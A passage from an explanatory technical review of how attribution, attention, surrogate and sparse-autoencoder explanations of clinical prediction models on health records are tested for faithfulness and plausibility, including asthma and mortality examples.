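- For the inhaler, the gradient is 0.2 + 0.3x₂ = 0.2 + 0.3α. Its average from 0 to 1 is 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35.
- For the blood test, the gradient is 0.3x₁ = 0.3α. Its average is 0.15.

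The two attributions add up to 0.5, as they always must. The 0.3 that arises only when both features are present is split evenly between them. Removing the inhaler code would therefore lower the risk by 0.5, to 0.1, even though the code's attribution is only 0.35.

The gradient at the patient's own input can miss a feature's influence, because the prediction may have levelled off there. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, which would suggest that x had no influence. Integrated gradients also counts the gradients along the rise, so it attributes the full increase of 1 to x.

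The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline in the asthma example had been a patient with many eosinophils but no inhaler, the inhaler would get 0.5 and the blood test 0. Other reasonable methods divide the credit differently. For a function equal to the smaller of two inputs, with values of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while a method based on Shapley values gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these somewhat subjective. They argued for integrated gradients from a list of properties that any attribution should have, and claimed that only their method qualifies. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to this claim, and prove that integrated gradients is the only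 qualifying method under other sets of conditions.

BERT-LER represents each code as a vector of 768 numbers, so the method computes an attribution for each number and adds them up. The baseline for most codes is a vector of zeros. For age, sex and race it is the average vector of the category, and for test results it is the middle of the range. A vector of zeros is convenient but doesn't represent a real patient, so the network's predictions near it may mean little.

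Du and colleagues chose integrated gradients over deleting codes one at a time because it doesn't need more model runs for longer records. The saving is modest for BERT-LER because its input has at most 512 tokens. Deletion would therefore need at most 512 runs per patient, while Sundararajan and colleagues estimate 20 to 300 for integrated gradients.

### What the method singled out

The researchers averaged each code's attributions over the test patients and reduced the scores of rare codes. For loss of asthma control, the highest-scoring codes included those for asthma severity, reliever inhalers such as albuterol, combined inhalers for more severe asthma, montelukast, obesity and Black or African American race. Almost all are established risk factors or signs of severe disease.

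However, many of these items would rank near the top of almost any list because of the study's design. Patients needed an asthma diagnosis and regular asthma medication to enter the cohort, so codes for these are common in their records. Reliever prescriptions are also part of the outcome, since six or more in a year count as loss of control. A model could therefore partly succeed by predicting more albuterol for people who already take it.

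Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) also ranked high, even though the study excluded patients with COPD. Some patients with a COPD code evidently remained in the data.

For test results, Du and colleagues fitted a line through each test's attributions across the ten bands and ranked the tests by slope. Higher body mass index was associated with a higher predicted risk of losing control, while higher oxygen saturation, vitamin D and iron were associated with a lower predicted risk. The ranking could miss a test if both very high and very low results are dangerous, because its line could be flat.

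The kidney results show how easy it is to explain a finding after the fact. Higher blood urea and higher estimated kidney filtration were both associated with lower risk. The paper attributes this to healthy kidneys, but high urea usually indicates poor kidney function, so the explanation fits only the filtration result.

On EHRSHOT's anaemia task, high red blood cell counts pointed towards a normal result. Female sex, old age, functional gut disorders and the chemotherapy drug gemcitabine pointed towards an abnormal one. So did hydroxyurea, but the researchers found only limited support for this in the literature, citing a report of one patient whose red blood cells broke down. Simpler explanations are that hydroxyurea suppresses the bone marrow, which makes red blood cells, and that doctors prescribe it for sickle cell disease and some blood cancers, which often cause anaemia. The attribution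 can't distinguish an effect of the drug from the reason for prescribing it.

### Why ordering a test can predict illness

Doctors order tests when something worries them, so the order carries information before anyone knows the result. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured this in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. After adjusting for age, sex and race, they found that having had the test was associated with three-year survival for 233 of 272 common tests. Most of these tests were associated with a higher risk of death, but 22 were associated with better survival, including some that doctors order at routine check-ups. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the order predicted survival more accurately than the result did.

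Few healthy people have their blood taken at 4 a.m., so the time of a test can be a sign of illness even when the result is normal. Agniel and colleagues report that 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m. were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at that time.

Sicker patients also have more data. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia and found that those in poor health had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthiest. A model can therefore learn to treat a long list of tests as a sign of illness, whatever the results.

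Using the orders is legitimate, since they are in the record when the model makes its prediction. But their predictive value depends on local testing habits. If a hospital starts running a standard set of tests on everyone, an order no longer indicates that a doctor was worried, and the model will overstate the risk. A score that mostly reflects doctors' suspicions is also of limited use to those doctors, because they already know what they suspect.

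In BERT-LER, the attribution for a test reflects both its result and the fact that it was ordered. Du and colleagues warn that tests such as urea and osmolality may partly indicate that a patient was in hospital. Including test results added 1.8 points for exacerbations, compared with their version without results. To measure what the ordering adds, they would also need a version with diagnoses, drugs and procedures but no tests.

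The same problem affects the asthma labels, and the model may partly be predicting who goes to the doctor. Two outpatient visits with an asthma code count as symptoms, so a patient with well-controlled asthma who attends two routine check-ups would be labeled as having lost control.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

Du and colleagues support their explanations by noting that the top items match known risk factors. This shows that the explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful. A faithful explanation correctly describes what the model's prediction depends on.

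Suppose a model relies mainly on how many tests a patient has had. Patients with many tests also tend to have many albuterol prescriptions, so an attribution method that spreads credit over related codes may rank albuterol first. A doctor would find that ranking convincing and trust a model that will fail when the hospital changes its testing policy. If another method correctly showed that the model depends on the number of tests, the doctor might reject that explanation because it makes no medical sense.

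Sundararajan and colleagues describe a similar problem with images. One way to check an attribution is to see whether it highlights the object in the picture. For a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, their method also highlighted the leaf. That would count as an error under this check, but the network may have used the leaf to recognise the butterfly.

The top items for asthma also largely matched those from RETAIN and XGBoost. This agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, because all three models learned from the same patients and labels and could have picked up the same biases. Du and colleagues acknowledge that they checked the explanations only by judgement, and they leave quantitative tests of faithfulness and stability to future work.

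## Testing explanations and internal features

An explanation's plausibility and faithfulness need separate tests. Clinicians can judge plausibility by reading the explanation. To test faithfulness, researchers change a patient's record and check whether the prediction changes as the explanation implies. On hospital records, gradient-based scores have generally passed such tests more reliably than attention weights. Researchers have also extracted internal features from the networks. Doctors can recognise many of these, but a large share change when the extraction is repeated.

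### The deletion test

The usual way to test an explanation is to delete the codes it scores highest. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of an exacerbation for an asthma patient with six codes in their record, and two explanation methods each rank two of those codes as most important.

| Codes | Risk after deleting them | Drop | Risk from these codes alone | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
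| Steroid course, emergency visit | 12% | 18 points | 27% | 3 points |
| Reliever inhaler, obesity | 27% | 3 points | 12% | 18 points |
| Average random pair | 23% | 7 points | 16% | 14 points |

Comprehensiveness is how far the prediction drops after deleting the record entries an explanation cites. Sufficiency is the gap between the original prediction and the one made from those entries alone. A faithful explanation has a large drop and a small gap, as the one citing the steroid course and emergency visit does. A doctor might find an explanation citing the inhaler and obesity just as sensible, but deleting those two entries affects the prediction less than deleting a random pair.

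Deleting entries from a record to see whether the prediction changes can mislead. If a hypertension diagnosis and a blood-pressure drug carry the same information, deleting either one may change nothing, even though the model uses both. A record with deletions may also look unlike any real patient's, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. Researchers can replace a measurement with a typical value or the patient's nearest other result, but a diagnosis code has no such substitute.

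Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, measured faithfulness and plausibility on intensive care records. Their faithfulness score is based on how much the prediction changes as they replace more of the top-scored events. Their plausibility score is the AUROC for picking out measurements that indicate severe organ failure. The table shows four of the methods they compared, applied to a pretrained transformer.

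| Method | Faithfulness | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TSR (gradients, rescaled over time) | 0.054 | 0.573 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.051 | 0.549 |
| WinIT (removes values in time windows) | 0.030 | 0.611 |
| Attention | 0.019 | 0.539 |
| Random scores | 0.003 | 0.502 |

Of the four methods, WinIT gave the most plausible explanations, but they were much less faithful than those from integrated gradients, so a hospital that chose by plausibility would have picked a much less faithful method.

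### Attention weights as explanations

Attention weights are convenient as explanations because the network already computes them. Rasmy and colleagues displayed them for Med-BERT. In the first two layers, codes mostly attended to others in the same visit or to the same code in other visits. Medically meaningful links, such as one from a diabetes code to a code for long-term insulin use, appeared in the middle layers. In the last layers, which are closest to the prediction, the patterns were "diffused and difficult to interpret". For TransformEHR, Yang and colleagues state that attention weights identified the top indicators for its predictions. Neither article describes a deletion test.

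A high attention weight doesn't guarantee a large effect, because attention multiplies each weight by a value vector. If those values were single numbers, a code with a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0.1 would contribute 0.06, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a value of 2 would contribute 0.4. After the first layer, the vector at each position also contains information from other codes, so a high weight on a diabetes code may reflect information that its vector took from another code in an earlier layer. For a similar reason, the survey *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (2021) cautions against reading attention directly as a contribution to the prediction.

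Studies of clinical text reached the same conclusion. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) reports that attention made recurrent networks much more accurate on five tasks, but that treating its weights as explanations was "unwarranted". *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) recounts that Jain and Wallace showed attention can give misleading explanations, and that Wiegreffe and Pinter argued such explanations are often plausible even when they aren't faithful.

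Still, attention weights contain some information. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022), which covers general text and image tasks, found that raw attention in transformers had an average comprehensiveness of 0.136, compared with 0.028 for random scores.

Combining attention with gradients seems to work better. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, tested six methods on diagnosis codes and laboratory results from MIMIC-IV, using three networks and three tasks. Weighting each attention score by how strongly the prediction responds to it beat random scores in all six combinations of network and task where the method could be used. Integrated gradients, which *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* applies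 to asthma, beat random scores in all nine combinations. LIME and DeepLIFT each lost to random scores in three of the nine.

Gradient-weighted attention beat integrated gradients in four of six comparisons. If the two methods were equally good, it would win at least four about a third of the time by chance. It also ran about 15 times faster, which is a clearer advantage. Fan and colleagues didn't test raw attention, so their results don't support the raw-attention displays used for Med-BERT.

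Pretraining may make raw attention less faithful. In tests by Yeo and colleagues, attention had a faithfulness score of 0.053 on a transformer without pretraining and 0.019 on the pretrained version, while integrated gradients fell only from 0.060 to 0.051. The result comes from one network design, but it's a reason not to assume that attention in a pretrained model explains its predictions.

### X-FEMR: explaining a copy of the model

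In *X-FEMR*, Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to imitate the predictions of CLMBR-T, the Stanford model, and then explained the small transformer instead of CLMBR-T itself. They did this for two EHRSHOT tasks, predicting hospital stays of at least a week and predicting transfers to intensive care.

The copy, or surrogate, has three layers and receives the code, numerical value, text and time of each event before the prediction. The researchers trained one version on CLMBR-T's predicted probabilities and another on its yes-or-no predictions. They explained the second version's predictions with SHAP, which estimates how much each item changes a prediction, on average, when it is added to different subsets of the other items. Numerical values and timing contributed more than the codes themselves. The most frequent codes among the important events were vital signs,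 such as heart rate and blood pressure.

To check the explanations, Huang and colleagues counted how many important events were on lists of clinically validated predictors. The share was 31% for long stays and 27% for transfers. They consider this good alignment, but they don't report the share for randomly chosen events. Vital signs are very common in hospital records, so a random selection might also include many of them.

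That check concerns plausibility. Faithfulness depends on how closely the surrogate copies CLMBR-T, and the evidence of a close match is weak. The reported scores appear to measure agreement with CLMBR-T's yes-or-no predictions. If so, CLMBR-T flagged only about four of about 490 test patients for intensive care, and the surrogate flagged one of those four. For long stays, the surrogate flagged 60% of the patients CLMBR-T had flagged, but 59% of the patients it flagged were ones CLMBR-T had not. The surrogate also accepts at most 2,048 events, while the average record had about 2,400 and CLMBR-T can use nearly 6,000.

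The researchers acknowledge the mismatch between the two models. They could have tested the explanations directly by deleting the events marked as important, rerunning CLMBR-T, and checking whether its output changed more than when random events were deleted.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

Attribution scores show which parts of a record influenced a prediction, but not what the network computed from them. The network's intermediate results are the vectors, or activations, that each layer produces for each code. The individual numbers in these vectors are hard to interpret because a concept such as kidney failure may be spread over many of them, and each number may help represent many concepts.

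A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts. It is a second, small network that converts an activation vector h into a much longer list of features z, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs h from the few that remain:

z = TopK(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make the squared difference between h and ĥ small, and leaves the original network unchanged. Because only a few features can be active at once, each one has to account for a pattern that occurs often. The features have no names, so researchers infer each feature's meaning from the codes that activate it.

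### From single codes to clinical patterns

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, applied sparse autoencoders to FlatASCEND, a model with 14.5 million parameters that predicts the next code in a patient's record. They turned its vectors of 384 numbers into 3,072 features, with 16 active at a time. The records came from MIMIC-IV and INSPECT, an outpatient dataset.

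On INSPECT, 45.7% of the features at the network's input responded to a single token, and the average was 2.9 tokens per feature. By layer 6, the average had risen to 29.9, and almost no feature responded to only one token. Most features at that layer still drew over half of their activity from one category, such as drugs or laboratory tests. One feature in the intensive care data responded to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, the combination used to sedate patients on ventilators. Another responded mainly to high troponin, a sign of heart damage, but also to high white blood cell counts.

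The network seems to combine codes into broader patterns. But FlatASCEND's vocabulary for the INSPECT data has only 220 tokens, so a feature that responds to 30 of them covers about a seventh of it. Some of these features may be too broad to have a clear meaning.

A feature can also seem to represent a diagnosis that merely co-occurs with the ones it responds to. *TRAIL-UKB* (Antal, Csutora and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a catalogue of 7,712 features from a transformer trained on UK Biobank diagnoses. For example, a feature might get 80% of its activity from reflux codes and 20% from ulcer codes. If 30% of reflux patients and 40% of ulcer patients also have gastritis, gastritis should accompany 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 40% = 32% of the feature's activity, even if it has no effect on the feature. Only a higher figure suggests that the feature reflects gastritis as well. The catalogue also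 includes features that reflect how the data were recorded, which could help a hospital identify patterns that may not hold elsewhere.

### Predicting deaths from the features

Sainsbury and colleagues also tested how much useful information the features keep. They averaged the features over each patient's record and fitted a logistic regression to predict death. They did the same with the original activations and with token counts. The table gives AUROC, including results for eICU, an intensive care database from 208 hospitals.

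| Records used | Sparse features | Original activations | Token counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| eICU, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| INSPECT, first year, death within three years | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |
| MIMIC-IV, full record | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| eICU, full record | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| INSPECT, full record | 0.929 | 0.811 | 0.767 |

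The sparse features did best with full records. But a full record can include orders for comfort care or the withdrawal of treatment, which nearly reveal the outcome. The paper mentions removing the death token from the token counts but not from the other two inputs, so those may have contained it.

When the researchers used only early records, the original activations did best on all three datasets. Converting them into sparse features made them easier to interpret but reduced accuracy somewhat. The sparse features did worse than simple counts of codes on MIMIC-IV and INSPECT, although the INSPECT comparison included only 41 deaths.

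The features were also worse than the original activations at predicting length of stay, even with full records. On INSPECT, they explained 13% of the variation, compared with 67% for the activations. On MIMIC-IV, the gap was under 3 percentage points. Sainsbury and colleagues suggest that sparsity keeps strong signals of distinct events and discards the small differences needed to predict a quantity. However, allowing 128 active features instead of 16 made the INSPECT predictions worse than guessing the average stay. More active features should preserve more information, so overfitting in the regression may be part of the problem.

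### Do the features stay the same?

If a feature is a real part of how the network works, a new autoencoder trained on the same activations should find it again. At layer 6 of FlatASCEND, only 21% of features recurred across three runs with different random starting weights. Antal and colleagues found that 53% of the features with enough data recurred in at least two of three runs. Their network has only two layers and they used a different criterion for a match, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Either way, a hospital shouldn't treat a single feature as an established property of its model.

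Recurring features may still have no effect on predictions. To test for an effect, Sainsbury and colleagues switched off features linked to a high INR, a measure of slow blood clotting, and checked whether the model still predicted a higher INR after warfarin, a drug that raises it. In three of four experiments, this changed the model's link between warfarin and a higher INR more than switching off random features did on average, but in one of those three the link became stronger instead of weaker. All four results fell within the range for random features.

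Yeo and colleagues had more success with a sparse autoencoder whose features each cover a few measurements and specific periods of time. On the pretrained transformer, it scored 0.076 for faithfulness, compared with 0.054 for the best other method. The researchers trained the part that selects features so that the selected features reproduce the model's predictions and removing them changes those predictions. This gave the method an advantage, because the training goal is similar to what the deletion test measures.

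### Transcoders in INTERVenE

Replacing activations with an imperfect reconstruction can change the very prediction that researchers want to explain. Oded and Shahar (2026), in *INTERVenE*, avoid this with sparse transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it uses the input of a processing step inside a layer to estimate the step's output, y. The researchers attach it by replacing y with

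y + (ŷ − stop(ŷ))

where ŷ is the transcoder's estimate and "stop" tells the software to treat its contents as a constant when it computes gradients. The bracket is always zero, so the prediction stays exactly the same. But the gradient can still pass through ŷ, which shows how sensitive the prediction is to each sparse feature. Multiplying each feature's value by its gradient and adding up the results gives a score for every item in the record.

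The items are named clinical states and trends, such as high glucose or falling glucose, so the scores are easy to read. In 300 test patients from MIMIC-IV, severely low levels of albumin, a blood protein, raised the predicted risk of death the most, while a falling level of one liver enzyme lowered it. Both effects are plausible, but the paper reports no deletion test for these scores. The scores rely on the gradient at the patient's own record, so they can miss effects that integrated gradients would capture. Oded and Shahar say that the scores don't fully account for an individual prediction, and they have not tested whether the scores stay the same when the model is retrained.

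### What a hospital can check

A hospital can run a deletion test without outcome labels or access to a model's weights, as long as it has the explanations and can submit altered records. It could delete the ten highest-scored codes from each of a few hundred records, then compare the change in predicted risk with the change from deleting ten random codes of similar frequency. It could also delete all tests with normal results to check whether the model depends on local testing habits. If the predicted risks fall sharply, the model is probably using the test orders themselves as a sign of illness.

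With access to the model's weights, the hospital could also look for internal features that reflect recording practices. It should extract the features several times and rely only on those that recur. It would then have to change those features and measure the effect on predictions, because a recognisable feature may have little influence.

None of these studies tested whether explanations improve clinical decisions. In the study by Yeo and colleagues, four clinicians gave the feature labels average ratings of 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5, and they generally preferred written explanations based on the features. But a language model wrote both the labels and the explanations, and in a separate test without the labels, the advantage largely disappeared. Antal and colleagues state that they haven't established that their catalogue is more useful to clinicians than simpler summaries. A direct test would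 give some doctors only the predicted risk and others the risk with an explanation, then measure which group makes better decisions. It would include cases where the model is wrong.
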